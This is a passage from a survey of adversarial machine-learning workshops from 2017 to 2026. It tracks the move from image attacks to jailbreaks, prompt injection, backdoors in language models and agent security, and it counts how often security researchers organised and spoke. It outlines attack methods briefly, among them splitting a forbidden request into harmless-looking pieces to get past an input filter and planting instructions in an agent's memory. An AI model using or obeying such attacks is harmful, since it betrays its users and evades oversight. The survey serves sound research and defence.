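The second half of the study tested models on unfamiliar inputs that were not designed to mislead them. Because ChatGPT had learned from text up to 2021, the researchers chose two data sets released in 2022. On 331 product reviews from the Indian shop Flipkart, ChatGPT scored 60.6 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect. This matched the score of DeBERTa-L, a model with only 435 million parameters. On 100 medical dialogues with 50 possible diagnoses, ChatGPT scored 20.2, text-davinci-003 19.6 and random guessing 4.0.

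Wang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT understands dialogue better than other language models, but a lead of 0.6 on 100 cases over a model that isn't a chatbot is thin evidence. They admit that product reviews and medical questions are common on the internet, so the models may already have been familiar with both. In a small translation test with 30 altered English sentences, ChatGPT did worse than text-davinci-003 but better than two models built to translate into Chinese.

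The samples were small because ChatGPT did not yet have an API and one co-author in the United States ran every test. Some of the other authors lived in mainland China, where ChatGPT was unavailable. The authors warned that their results applied to the 13 February 2023 version and might change with the next update.

### 2024: one workshop at each conference, and sometimes two

By 2024 each of the three conferences had a workshop solely about the safety or security of generative models. ICLR's *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models* met in Vienna on 11 May, organised by Yisen Wang of Peking University and seven others. The call for papers on the workshop's website at ICLR (2024) listed 11 topics. Adversarial attacks and backdoors had one topic each, and others included copyright, plagiarism and false statements. The list did not mention jailbreaks or prompt injection. Chaowei Xiao was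 both an organiser and an invited speaker, which the NeurIPS guidance for 2026 forbids. ICLR also held *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that year, which covered much the same topics. A workshop with the same name as the first met in August 2026 at KDD, a data-mining conference (KDD's *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists the location as Jeju, South Korea).

The *Next Generation of AI Safety* workshop, held at ICML in Vienna on 26 July, focused on five emerging trends in AI. Its organisers wrote in their call (ICML, 2024) that future systems would need new safety techniques in areas such as content moderation, synthetic data and training methods. They argued that open and personalised models had widened the range of uses, and that developers had to trade safety against efficiency.

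*Red Teaming GenAI*, held at NeurIPS in Vancouver that December, focused on attacks. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. The organisers' call (NeurIPS, 2024) included security holes, harmful or discriminatory output, privacy breaches and copyright violations among those flaws. This is a much broader idea of an attack than the 2017 workshop's, and no single measure of success fits it, since an answer that violates copyright may still be accurate.

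The tentative programme had seven invited talks, including one by Andy Zou, who had led a well-known study of automated text jailbreaks the year before, and one by Vitaly Shmatikov, a security researcher at Cornell Tech. The organisers especially emphasised quantitative tests but warned that benchmarks go out of date because models become "excessively tailored" to them.

### 2025: trust in applications, and locks on models

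ICLR's workshop *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* took place in Singapore on 28 April 2025. Its seven organisers came from Columbia, Harvard, the University of Maryland and Adobe. Robustness was one of its eight topics, which also included fairness, explanations of a model's answers, and regulation.

ICLR lists eight contributed talks in two sessions. Judging by their titles, two described attacks, one of them on a popular format for compressing models so that they run on ordinary computers. A third talk, *ASIDE*, addressed the weakness that Perez and Ribeiro had measured. It proposed changing the design of language models so that they process instructions and data differently, even when the words are the same.

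The victim in a backdoor attack is usually the model's user. At *Lock-LLM*, which met in San Diego on 6 December 2025, the victim was mostly the model's owner. NeurIPS's *Lock-LLM* (2025) lists five kinds of lock that the organisers wanted:

- "Un-distillable" models would resist people who train a copy on the model's answers.
- "Un-finetunable" models would resist further training that removes their refusals or changes their behaviour in other ways.
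- "Un-compressible" models would resist people who shrink them without permission.
- "Un-editable" models would resist the insertion of false facts.
- "Un-usable" models would carry watermarks or other marks by which an owner could trace misuse.

These locks could protect the public, for instance by preventing someone from stripping the safety training from a downloaded model. They could also stop a hospital or a small company from adapting a model for good reasons. Albert and colleagues asked in 2020 whom a defence protects, and that question applies here too. The organisers invited papers on ethical issues, including access equity.

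Tianlong Chen of the University of North Carolina organised the workshop with six others, including Bo Li, who had also helped run the 2017 workshop. The eight keynote speakers included Dawn Song, another 2017 organiser, and Zico Kolter, one of that year's prizewinners. Submissions were due on 15 September and decisions on 22 September. Papers already accepted to the NeurIPS main track were checked only for relevance. Authors could choose to publish their papers in a Springer volume, an exception to the rule that NeurIPS workshops are non-archival.

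The *Lock-LLM Workshop* at NeurIPS 2025 lists 39 papers, by this reference's count, and identifies them only by author. The programme set aside ten minutes each for a best paper and a runner-up but did not name either.

### 2026: agents

An agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for example by browsing the web, running programs or booking a trip. Prompt injection is more dangerous for an agent than for a chatbot because the agent can act on the injected instructions.

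Song, Chenguang Wang of UC Santa Cruz and six others ran the first *Agents in the Wild* workshop at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. They described it in ICLR's *Agents in the Wild* as "the first dedicated venue" for the safety and security of agents in use. They treated agents separately because an agent can make real decisions that nobody can undo. They received 235 submissions and expected 800 people.

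The call for papers (ICLR, 2026) listed 12 topics, one of which covered security, privacy and robustness together. Others included hallucination, fairness and coordination between agents. The organisers accepted ten-page papers and four-page short papers, but not papers written by AI. They ended the day with awards, though ICLR's listing of the session does not name the winners.

A second edition followed at ICML in Seoul in July, and the third will meet at NeurIPS in Sydney in December. The three editions of AdvML-Frontiers were spread over nearly two and a half years. Only Wang, Kyle Montgomery and Zhun Wang helped organise both the first edition and the one in Seoul. Song was instead an invited speaker in Seoul, alongside Yoshua Bengio (ICML (2026)). Xinyun Chen, one of the new organisers, had run the 2021 ICLR workshop on security and safety.

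The proposals show how fast the systems were changing. In their abstract for the ICML workshop in Seoul, the organisers cited OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had enabled agent-only online communities with little human oversight. For the NeurIPS workshop in Sydney, *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, they added persistent memory, which lets an agent keep information from one task to the next. An attacker who gets a false instruction into that memory might affect later tasks as well as the current one.

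Another workshop, in Paris in December, is about why these attacks work. It follows a workshop of the same name at EurIPS, a European machine-learning conference, which included a talk on attacks against agents with access to programmers' tools (EurIPS's *Foundations of Language Model Security*). In NeurIPS's *Foundations of Language Model Security*, the organisers trace prompt injection to the lack of a hard separation between instructions and data. They also point to an older security problem, the "confused deputy", in which a program with wide permissions acts on behalf of somebody who lacks them. An assistant that obeys a line in a stranger's e-mail is a confused deputy, because it has permission to open its user's files and the stranger does not.

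The same organisers say that some designs now give provable security in specific settings but tend to make the system less useful. They want to know whether this is a flaw of current designs or a limit on any secure system. Certified defences for images have a similar drawback, lowering accuracy on clean pictures by about 20 points in the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

By this report's count, none of the 102 workshop titles that NeurIPS announced for December 2026 contains the word "adversarial". The two that contain "security" are the workshops on agents and on language models. Broader workshops may still include work on attacking image classifiers, but the titles no longer show a workshop devoted to it.

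### How to measure an attack that has no fixed limit

Measuring a jailbreak's success requires judging whether the reply is harmful, whereas a program can count an image classifier's errors by comparing its labels with the correct ones. Qi and colleagues read the replies themselves in their study of image jailbreaks, while Schaeffer and colleagues had another language model judge them.

Any judge makes mistakes, and these matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose that a share p of the replies is truly harmful, and that the judge flags a share a of the harmful replies and a share b of the harmless ones. The measured success rate is then

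a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose a judge correctly marks 95% of successful attacks as successful, but also marks 5% of failed attacks as successful. If the true attack success rate is 50%, the measured rate is also 50%, but if the true rate is 2%, the measured rate is 6.8%. Suppose another group tests a worse defence, with a true rate of 4%, and its judge also recognises 95% of successful attacks but mislabels only 1% of failed ones. That group will report 4.8%, and a reader who compares the two papers will choose the worse defence.

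A harmful reply may also be useless to the person who asked for it. *The Jailbreak Tax*, another of the 2025 ICLR talks, tested this by training models to refuse mathematics questions, whose answers are easy to check. The jailbreaks got the models to answer, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. A judge who checked only whether the models refused would have counted these jailbreaks as complete successes.

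Success rates are also hard to compare when they are based on different numbers of attempts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time, and AE Studio's researchers noted that an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Two papers could therefore correctly report 5% and 64% for the same attack on the same model.

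For images, ε limits how much an attacker may change, and AutoAttack runs the same search against every defence. Text has no such agreed limit, and *SoK* (2026), an October survey of prompt injection, calls the space of attacks "unbounded" in its title. Passing a test therefore shows only that a defence stopped the attacks that somebody thought to try. In October 2025, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tried harder to break 12 published defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

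In January 2024, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models that Perez and Ribeiro tested, and it has long since replaced the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, so nobody can repeat either study's main experiments. By contrast, anyone can still download image classifiers from 2018 through RobustBench and attack them again.

Some of the researchers who spent years on image attacks think the field has become harder to judge as a result. In a 2025 position paper, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued that problems in adversarial machine learning had become less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They pointed out that progress had been slow even on small changes to images, and warned that another decade of work might achieve little. The organisers of the Paris workshop similarly want to leave behind the "cat-and-mouse game of attacks and defenses", and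 ask for evaluations that are reproducible rather than "fragile and hackable". They also want a shared definition of security for language models, comparable to differential privacy, the standard mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result.

The counterargument is that the new threats are realistic, because many criminals would gain from an assistant that sends them its user's files and few would gain from changing every pixel of a photograph by 8/255. Language models and agents are the kind of target that the organisers of the 2020 ICLR workshop had asked researchers to study. Image results also took years to become comparable, since AutoAttack came out six years after the paper that named adversarial examples.

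Both arguments are sound, but the complaint about comparison applies much more to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. In a prompt injection test, the researcher chooses the attacker's goal, so a program can check whether the attack achieved it. Perez and Ribeiro checked the model's output for a particular sentence. AgentDojo, a 2024 test by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, checks whether an agent has carried out the attacker's task, so no judge has to decide what counts as harm. Researchers still need to fix the number of attempts and the choice of attacks in advance, but they can state both.

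The replacement of models is harder to deal with. One option is to have everybody use the same publicly downloadable model. The cloud company Lambda described such an experiment, which it contributed to the Rio workshop, in *ICLR 2026* (2026). Every team's agent ran on the same open model, and the teams could change only the code around it, such as its prompts and fallback rules. The organisers logged more than 103,000 contests in 31 scenarios, including finance, health care and cybersecurity. Using one model makes the teams comparable, but the results may not hold for another model, and companies will keep moving to new ones.

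Evaluation has since become a subject for workshops in its own right. The first invited talk in Rio was Liu's *From LLMs to Agents* (2026), on the difficulty of evaluating agents, and one of the workshops due to meet in Atlanta in December has the title *Can We Trust the Judge?*

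## How often security researchers organised and spoke

At the four workshops from 2017 to 2020, security researchers held 16 of the 26 organisers' places (62%) but only 3 of the 23 invited speakers' places (13%). At four later workshops, from 2021 to 2023, they held 3 of the 36 organisers' places (8%) and 8 of the 35 invited speakers' places (23%). These are this reference's own counts, and the later ones depend on some borderline judgements.

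### Who counts

Someone counts here as a security researcher if their own or their employer's page at the time listed computer security as a main field. Work on machine learning qualifies if the page describes it as security. Nicolas Papernot qualifies because, according to USENIX's *Nicolas Papernot, Google Brain*, he worked in 2019 on "the security and privacy of machine learning" and had held a Google fellowship in security and privacy as a doctoral student.

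Privacy research alone does not qualify someone as a security researcher, so this count excludes Kamalika Chaudhuri. Research on attacks alone does not qualify either, because nearly everyone on these programmes would then count. The count therefore also excludes Aniruddha Saha, an organiser of the 2023 backdoor workshop at NeurIPS, although Saha's dissertation, announced in UMBC's *Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision* (2022), was about backdoor attacks.

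Biographies were enough to classify Papernot, Dawn Song (MLSys' *Organizers* lists her fields as AI, deep learning, security and privacy) and 14 of the 16 keynote speakers in the 2022 and 2023 editions of AdvML-Frontiers. Somesh Jha's biography dates from 2022, but the count also applies it to his earlier appearances. Most other people were classified by their jobs, research groups and publications, which is a looser test than the definition requires. Access to everyone's old web pages might change a few classifications.

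The names come from the conferences' own listings and the workshops' websites. Two programmes don't say which talks were invited:

- For 2018, the NeurIPS workshop book names a speaker in the titles of six talks. The count leaves out Jerry Li's, which had a quarter-hour slot like those of some contributed papers.
- For ICML 2021, the count takes the 11 people who had half an hour each, since the other named speakers had five minutes. The panels support this. Ten of the 11 appear in ICML's *Discussion Panel #1* (2021) or ICML's *Discussion Panel #2* (2021), and none of the five-minute speakers does.

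### The counts

The table covers 11 workshops. It leaves out TSRML in 2022, the 2024 ICLR workshop on language models, the third edition of AdvML-Frontiers and everything from 2025 on. A dash means the list of organisers used for the count was incomplete. The columns headed "Security" exclude "doubtful" people.

| Workshop | Organisers | Security | Doubtful | Invited speakers | Security | Doubtful |
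|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| ICML 2019 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| ICLR 2020 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| ICLR 2021 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| ICML 2021 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| ICML 2022, AdvML-Frontiers | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| ICLR 2023, BANDS | – | – | – | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| ICML 2023, AdvML-Frontiers | – | – | – | 8 | 1 | 2 |
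| NeurIPS 2023, backdoors | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| NeurIPS 2024, Red Teaming GenAI | – | – | – | 7 | 1 | 0 |

These are the people in the "Security" columns:

| Workshop | Organisers | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | Papernot, Song | none |
| NeurIPS 2018 | Papernot, Florian Tramèr, Matt Fredrikson | Jha |
| ICML 2019 | Papernot, Tramèr, Song, Jha, Dan Boneh, David Evans, Patrick McDaniel | McDaniel |
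| ICLR 2020 | Papernot, Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Carmela Troncoso | Lujo Bauer |
| ICLR 2021 | Song | Alina Oprea, David Wagner, Ben Zhao |
| ICML 2021 | none | Carlini |
| ICML 2022 | Kathrin Grosse | Jha, Atul Prakash, Battista Biggio |
| ICLR 2023 | – | Wenbo Guo, Amir Houmansadr, Vitaly Shmatikov, Yang Zhang, Zhao |
| ICML 2023 | – | Lea Schönherr |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Eugene Bagdasaryan | Tramèr |
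| NeurIPS 2024 | – | Shmatikov |

McDaniel appears twice for 2019 because he both organised and spoke.

The doubtful cases are these:

- **Bo Li** organised in 2017, in 2019 and at both 2021 workshops, and spoke at both backdoor workshops in 2023. Her research has long combined machine learning with security and game theory.
- **Chang Liu** (organiser, 2017) and **Xinyun Chen** (organiser, ICLR 2021) both worked with Song at Berkeley, on security among other subjects.
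- **Yingjie Lao** and **Kok-Seng Wong** (organisers, NeurIPS 2023) work on hardware security and on data privacy and security respectively.
- **Una-May O'Reilly** (speaker, 2019 and ICML 2023) calls evolutionary computation and programming her passions in her 2023 biography. But she builds learning algorithms that imitate the arms races around malware and network attacks, and ICML lists her as an hour-long keynote speaker at a separate workshop on cybersecurity in 2022.
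- **Jihun Hamm** (speaker, ICML 2023) names "privacy and security" as one of several subjects within machine learning.
- **Ruoxi Jia** (speaker at both backdoor workshops) works on machine learning with an interest in security and privacy.
- **Adam Dziedzic** (speaker, NeurIPS 2023) studies machine learning, but his employer, CISPA, is a centre for information security.

### Organisers and speakers compared

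At each of the first four workshops, security researchers made up a larger share of the organisers than of the invited speakers. The gap was widest in 2019 and 2020, at more than 50 percentage points. Even if none of the doubtful organisers is counted as a security researcher and the one doubtful speaker is, security researchers still made up 62% of the organisers and only 17% of the speakers.

At the next four workshops with full lists, security researchers made up a larger share of speakers than of organisers, but the evidence for this reversal is much weaker than for the earlier pattern. If all the doubtful organisers counted and none of the doubtful speakers did, the two shares would be almost equal, at 22% and 23%, and organisers would have the larger share at ICLR 2021 and NeurIPS 2023. Only the 2022 edition of AdvML-Frontiers, with one of seven organisers and three of eight speakers,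 has a clear gap and no doubtful cases. The early pattern is real, but the later figures show only that it did not continue.

All four teams of organisers said they wanted to bring security and machine-learning researchers together. The 2018 organisers also said in their announcement on the NeurIPS website that invited speakers would connect the subject with areas such as accountability and formal verification, and would "stress social aspects of ML misuses". That would explain why they invited danah boyd, Marta Kwiatkowska and Been Kim, whose research, according to ICLR's *Organizers*, is about helping people communicate with complex models. In 2020 the organisers wanted people from machine learning, security, privacy, and fairness and ethics. They had four invited talks, enough for about one speaker from each area, and invited one security researcher.

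The number of security researchers who spoke is a poor measure of security's influence on the workshops. The 2017 workshop had no invited speaker from security, but Song and Papernot helped to organise it, and Papernot chaired one of its four sessions.

By 2022 machine-learning researchers were doing most of the organising. Sijia Liu, a lead organiser of AdvML-Frontiers, had a doctorate from Syracuse and had worked at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab before setting up a laboratory for "Optimization and Trustworthy AI" at Michigan State, according to Chen and Liu's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021). For these organisers, security researchers came from outside their field. Only one of the eight keynote speakers at the 2023 edition was clearly a security researcher, which is evidence against the idea that both groups simply invited people unlike themselves.

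BANDS doesn't fit either. At least five of its nine listed speakers come from security, the highest share in the table. One of its known organisers, Xiangyu Zhang, analyses software, often for security. Backdoors may also have suited security researchers better than small changes to images, because a backdoor resembles malicious code hidden in a program, but one workshop is too little evidence to establish that.

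### The people who recur

Sixteen people filled the 26 organiser positions at the four workshops from 2017 to 2020. Papernot organised all four, while Tramèr and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, each organised three.

Papernot had earned his doctorate at Pennsylvania State University under McDaniel, then joined Google Brain. He moved to the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute in the autumn of 2019, and Enigma 2020's *Speakers* still lists his subject as the security and privacy of machine learning. Tramèr was a doctoral student at Stanford under Boneh throughout his time as an organiser. He returned in 2023 as an invited speaker from ETH Zürich. Carlini organised only the 2020 workshop, but he was also a panellist in 2019 and an invited speaker at ICML 2021.

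Without Papernot and Tramèr, security researchers would hold 9 of the remaining 19 early places, or 47% instead of 62%, which is still well above their share of the speakers. Removing only these two probably understates their contribution, because their co-organisers in 2019 included their doctoral supervisors, McDaniel and Boneh. That team of ten was the largest of the four, and ICML (2019) lists seven people from security among its members. If the supervisors joined because of their students, the link between the fields depended more on these two young researchers than the count shows.

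None of Papernot, Tramèr and Carlini organised any of the four later workshops with full organiser lists. One likely reason is that the subject was getting its own conference, and running a conference leaves less time for one-day workshops. Papernot helped to found the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, which was first held in February 2023.

Bo Li and Song stayed involved for longer. Li appears six times in the table, four times as organiser and twice as speaker, more than anyone else. She was at Berkeley in 2017 and had moved to the University of Illinois by 2019, when the ICML call listed what appears to be her address there for questions about submissions. She also helped to run Lock-LLM in 2025. Whether to count her as a security researcher is doubtful each time, so her classification affects the totals more than any other individual's. Counting her as one would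 raise the share among organisers to 18 of 26 in the early period and 5 of 36 in the later one. Song organised workshops in 2017, 2019 and 2021, and the first *Agents in the Wild* workshop in 2026, so her involvement spans almost the whole period.

The most frequent invited speakers came from machine learning. Zico Kolter and Aleksander Madry each appear four times in the 11 programmes. Among security researchers, only Jha, Zhao and Shmatikov spoke more than once, and each spoke twice.

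### A second measure: the reviewers of 2020

A handful of organisers is a small sample, and one friendship can change its makeup. The programme committee, which reviews submissions, is larger. ICLR lists 41 members and their employers for the 2020 workshop.

By this reference's count, 15 of them (37%) were security researchers: Berkay Celik, Varun Chandrasekaran, Yizheng Chen, Giovanni Cherubin, Kassem Fawaz, Earlence Fernandes, Kathrin Grosse, Jamie Hayes, Sanghyun Hong, Matthew Jagielski, Jason Martin, Mahmood Sharif, Octavian Suciu, Shruti Tople and Yang Zhang. Three are counted because of their employers: Grosse and Zhang were at CISPA, and DSML's *Dependable and Secure Machine Learning* (2019) lists Martin at Intel's Security Solutions Lab. The other 12 are counted because of their research groups and publications. Seven more are doubtful, several because they work mainly on privacy: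 Anish Athalye, Aylin Caliskan, Adrià Gascón, Seda Gürses, Bogdan Kulynych, Catuscia Palamidessi and Congzheng Song. Including them would raise the share to 54%.

Either figure falls between the 25% of that workshop's invited speakers and the 80% of its organisers, so the link between the fields was broader than the list of organisers suggests. Most of the committee, 34 members, worked for different employers from the organisers. The other seven shared an employer with an organiser, three of them at EPFL, three at MIT and one at Google. Some of the 34 had other ties to the organisers, such as Celik, who had already written papers with Papernot. Reviewing a few four-page papers is also a much smaller commitment than organising a workshop, and it gives reviewers no say over the programme.

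Five of the 41 members of the 2020 committee later helped organise workshops in the table. Eric Wong and Dan Hendrycks worked on ICML 2021, Wong, Grosse and Pin-Yu Chen on AdvML-Frontiers, and Saha on the NeurIPS backdoor workshop. Only Grosse counts as a security researcher. Of the 44 committee members listed on the AdvML-Frontiers 2022 website, only Maksym Andriushchenko had been on the 2020 committee. The security reviewers of 2020 had evidently not become a standing group of reviewers for later workshops.

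### Whether the two categories still mean anything

Many of these people worked in both fields, so the counts arguably divide one community in two. Papernot won a best paper award at ICLR in 2017. The next year he spoke at a security workshop, where, according to CPS-VO's *Biblio*, he examined attacks on machine learning using Saltzer and Schroeder's principles for designing secure computer systems. Carlini has won awards at both ICML and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In his biography for AdvML-Frontiers, Biggio says he has served on the committees of ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR as well as two leading security conferences.

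Co-authorship makes the labels look even odder. Papernot, McDaniel, Jha and Celik worked with Ian Goodfellow and Ananthram Swami on a well-known 2017 security paper about attacking models using only the models' answers. In these counts, the first four are security researchers and Goodfellow isn't.

Researchers also took part in security events that covered machine learning. At a 2019 meeting of security specialists, Troncoso gave a keynote on protecting users against machine learning (USENIX, *ScAINet '19 Conference Program*, 2019). Tramèr chaired a privacy session at an IEEE workshop on deep learning and security the same year.

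The objection is strongest for Papernot, Tramèr and Carlini, who were early in their careers and best known for the security of machine learning itself. If they don't count as security researchers, security researchers' share of early organiser places falls from 16 of 26 to 8 of 26, or 31%, while their share of speakers stays at 13%. Five of those eight places belong to the ICML 2019 team. Without that workshop, the figures are 3 of 16 organisers and 2 of 16 speakers.

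How often security researchers organised and spoke at the early workshops therefore depends on whether Papernot, Tramèr and Carlini count as security researchers. Their training supports counting them, since all three had supervisors from security. Carlini, for example, studied under Wagner at Berkeley. But established security researchers without a special interest in machine learning were common only among the 2019 organisers.

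## How the subjects moved from images to language models

The share of AdvML-Frontiers papers on language models rose from 2% in 2022 to 13% in 2023 and at least 23% in 2024. These are this report's own counts, based mainly on titles.

### The count

A paper counts under "perception" if its title names pictures, video, sound or another sensor signal, or a task or model made for them, such as object tracking. It counts under "language" if its title names text, prompts, translation or a model that handles text, even if the model also handles pictures. Everything else goes in the last column, including theory, privacy, graphs, reinforcement learning and any paper whose title names no kind of data. The one exception is *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), which counts as language because its experiments used a language model, although its title mentions only "foundation models".

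The titles come from the 2019 ICML workshop (posters only), the 2020 ICLR workshop, AdvML-Frontiers 2022 and the 2023 ICML workshop. The 2023 page lists most papers twice, but the count includes each only once. A few of these papers are listed the other time under an earlier title. For example, the image jailbreak paper by Qi and colleagues also appears as *Introducing Vision into Large Language Models Expands Attack Surfaces and Failure Implications*.

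| Workshop | Papers | Perception | Language | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2019 | 33 | 4 (12%) | 0 | 29 (88%) |
| ICLR 2020 | 16 | 2 (13%) | 1 (6%) | 13 (81%) |
| ICML 2022 | 53 | 5 (9%) | 1 (2%) | 47 (89%) |
| ICML 2023 | 88 | 9 (10%) | 11 (13%) | 68 (77%) |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 31 | at least 2 | at least 7 (23%) | unknown |

The perception column greatly undercounts work on images, because images were the default in this field and authors had little reason to mention them. TRADES, a 2019 poster, used MNIST and CIFAR-10 in its experiments, but its title mentions only robustness and accuracy. The language column is fairly reliable, since authors who worked on language usually said so, but titles alone can't show how much work on images declined.

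The rise from 2022 to 2023 is probably not due to chance. If the 12 language papers had been spread at random among the 141 papers of the two editions, 2022 would have had at most one of them about 2% of the time. Three of the 11 language papers from 2023 are weaker cases: a guide to testing text systems, an attack on translation programs, and a paper on captions. Without them, language papers make up 9% of the 2023 edition.

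The subjects of the other eight include watermarks, phishing, attack strings that work on many inputs, and backdoors in models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Daniel Kang and colleagues borrowed techniques from ordinary computer security. One of these, which needs no gradient and has no perturbation limit ε, splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model join them. This can get past a filter that reads only the input.

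### 2024 and after

The 2024 figure is only a lower bound, because NeurIPS's *3rd Workshop on New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning (AdvML-Frontiers)* lists authors without titles. There are 31 papers on a recount, one more than the number given earlier. Other pages supply titles for six of them, and four of the six are about language models:

- Schaeffer and colleagues' study of image jailbreaks that fail to transfer.
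- A test of how well detectors find backdoors in language models.
- A benchmark for indirect prompt injection, by Ramakrishna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-PIRATE*, who report strong attack success rates against most of the models they tried.
- A position paper by Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), *Advancing NLP Security by Leveraging LLMs as Adversarial Engines*. They argue that language models could write more natural adversarial text for attacking other classifiers.

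Three more teams on the list have exactly the same members as teams that wrote 2024 papers on language models. The papers cover defending against jailbreaks, how prompts make a model break its rules, and watermarking generated text. This brings the total to at least seven of 31. At the 2023 rate, there would have been about four, so this minimum alone is weak evidence of a further rise. The real share could be much higher, since most of the titles are still missing.

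Researchers also had more places to send language papers by then. Papers on biased language-model judges and on honest AI agents went to another workshop that December, according to NeurIPS. A workshop series that covered the whole field may have lost language papers to newer workshops even as the subject grew.

No full list of papers from 2025 or 2026 allows a fair comparison. *Lock-LLM* published only its authors' names, and in a workshop that invites only work on language models, nearly all the papers would be about them regardless of trends in the wider field. The workshops' own names are a rougher guide. In the chronological table near the start, none of the 11 workshops up to 2023 mentions language models, generative AI or agents in its title, while six of the seven since then do. The table is a selection, but the contrast is large. It also suggests that much of the change came from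 new workshops with new organisers rather than from old ones changing their subject.

### Text and malware in the early workshops

Alongside work on images, the workshops held between 2017 and 2021 included papers on malware, spam, film reviews and machine-written text. In most of these early papers, the model labelled a text and the attacker tried to make it choose the wrong label. Attacks on image classifiers had the same goal, and researchers could measure success in the same way. Later systems wrote text and followed instructions, which gave attackers new targets.

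### Why the change came in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six months after submissions for the 2022 edition of AdvML-Frontiers closed on 27 May and eight months before the next edition met. The timing of the jump is therefore consistent with ChatGPT having caused it. But with only one edition on each side of the release, the timing is equally consistent with anything else that happened that winter being the cause.

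A rival explanation for the shift is the release of models that researchers could download. ChatGPT's weights have always been private, so nobody outside OpenAI could compute gradients through it. Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and open models built on it followed within weeks. Qi and colleagues needed such a model for their attack. Open models made some of the research possible, though ChatGPT is probably why so many people became interested.

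Interest in attacks on language models began before ChatGPT. Perez and Ribeiro finished their study of prompt injection in GPT-3 before ChatGPT came out. But such early work was rare, and the 2022 list shows that little of it had reached a general workshop on attacks.

Organisers also asked for new subjects, which is a second possible cause. But the request alone changed little at ICLR's 2020 workshop, held before ChatGPT existed. None of the accepted titles mentions malware, ad-blocking or voice assistants, the kinds of target its organisers had asked for.

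The timetable also counts against this explanation. In 2024 Salim and colleagues announced the accepted NeurIPS workshops on 2 August, and AdvML-Frontiers closed its submissions on 30 August. Some organisers had advertised earlier, but authors still had only weeks. For *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, one of the accepted papers, Yan, Mo and colleagues trained and tested many backdoored models. Yan posted the first version online on 31 August, a day after the deadline, so the team had almost certainly begun before the call appeared.

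The 2026 agents workshop had a similar schedule. According to ICLR, its call for papers opened on 11 January for a meeting on 26 April. Most of its 235 submissions must have built on work begun before January.

Two papers on the 2023 list, Kang's and another on adversarial prompts, were online by February 2023, five months before the workshop met and probably before its call for papers.

A call for papers can still decide where a finished paper goes, and these dates don't rule out that it also influences what people start on for the following year. But the organisers of the 2023 edition named ChatGPT among their reasons for widening the programme, so its release partly shaped their call. Interest among organisers also exceeded the room at the conference, and in 2024 Salim and colleagues turned down some strong proposals on language models to keep a balance of topics. A long-running security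 workshop, whose organisers had no part in these calls, made the same shift. Alina Oprea gave a keynote there in October 2024 on the security and privacy risks of generative AI, according to ACM (2024).

### Did researchers give up on images?

The third explanation is that researchers moved away from images because progress there had stalled. Progress had been slow. For example, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen only slightly at the larger perturbation limit.

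The timing counts against the idea that slow progress drove people away from images. If it had, they should have been leaving gradually by 2020 or 2021, but only one of the 53 papers in the 2022 edition was on language. Established subjects also continued after the shift. Five titles named adversarial training in 2022 and five in 2023, though the 2023 edition was larger, so their share fell.

Research outside the workshops has also continued. Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples that reached 13,697 entries. Waseda University (2026) has continued it since 15 September 2025 with a program trained on Carlini's choices, which had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, about a fifth of the old total. Some of these papers concern language models, and some will be mistakes, because the program includes any paper it scores at 40% or above. But the entries for August 2026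 include papers on robust pruned networks and traffic sign recognition, which would have fitted into the 2019 workshop.

Some of this work is presented at computer vision conferences. The call for papers for a workshop at CVPR 2025, one of the largest of these conferences, still included attacks on computer vision tasks, alongside several topics on foundation models. Part of the apparent change of subject at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR may be due to work moving to other conferences.

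Stalled progress on images explains why individual researchers changed subjects better than it explains the overall shift. Javier Rando had a paper on vision transformers at the 2022 edition and by 2025 was studying poisoned language models. Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped write the 2020 complaint about "toy" problems, had one paper on image filters and one on language-model backdoors at the 2023 edition. Frustration with images can't fully explain even these researchers' moves, because progress was no easier with language models, as all three argued in their 2025 position paper.

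The arrival of capable language models fits the dates best of the three explanations. Calls for papers then helped sort the new work into workshops. Slow progress on images may have made some experienced researchers more willing to switch, but there is little evidence that it determined when the shift happened.

### Poisoning, trackers and unreliable tests

The share of titles that name data poisoning or backdoors barely changed. By this reference's count, it was two of 33 in 2019, one of 16 in 2020, two of 53 in 2022 and five of 88 in 2023, or between 4% and 6% each time. These figures leave out the workshops devoted to backdoors. The targets did change. The 2019 papers attacked linear classifiers and training shared among several parties, while one 2023 paper put a backdoor into a language model.

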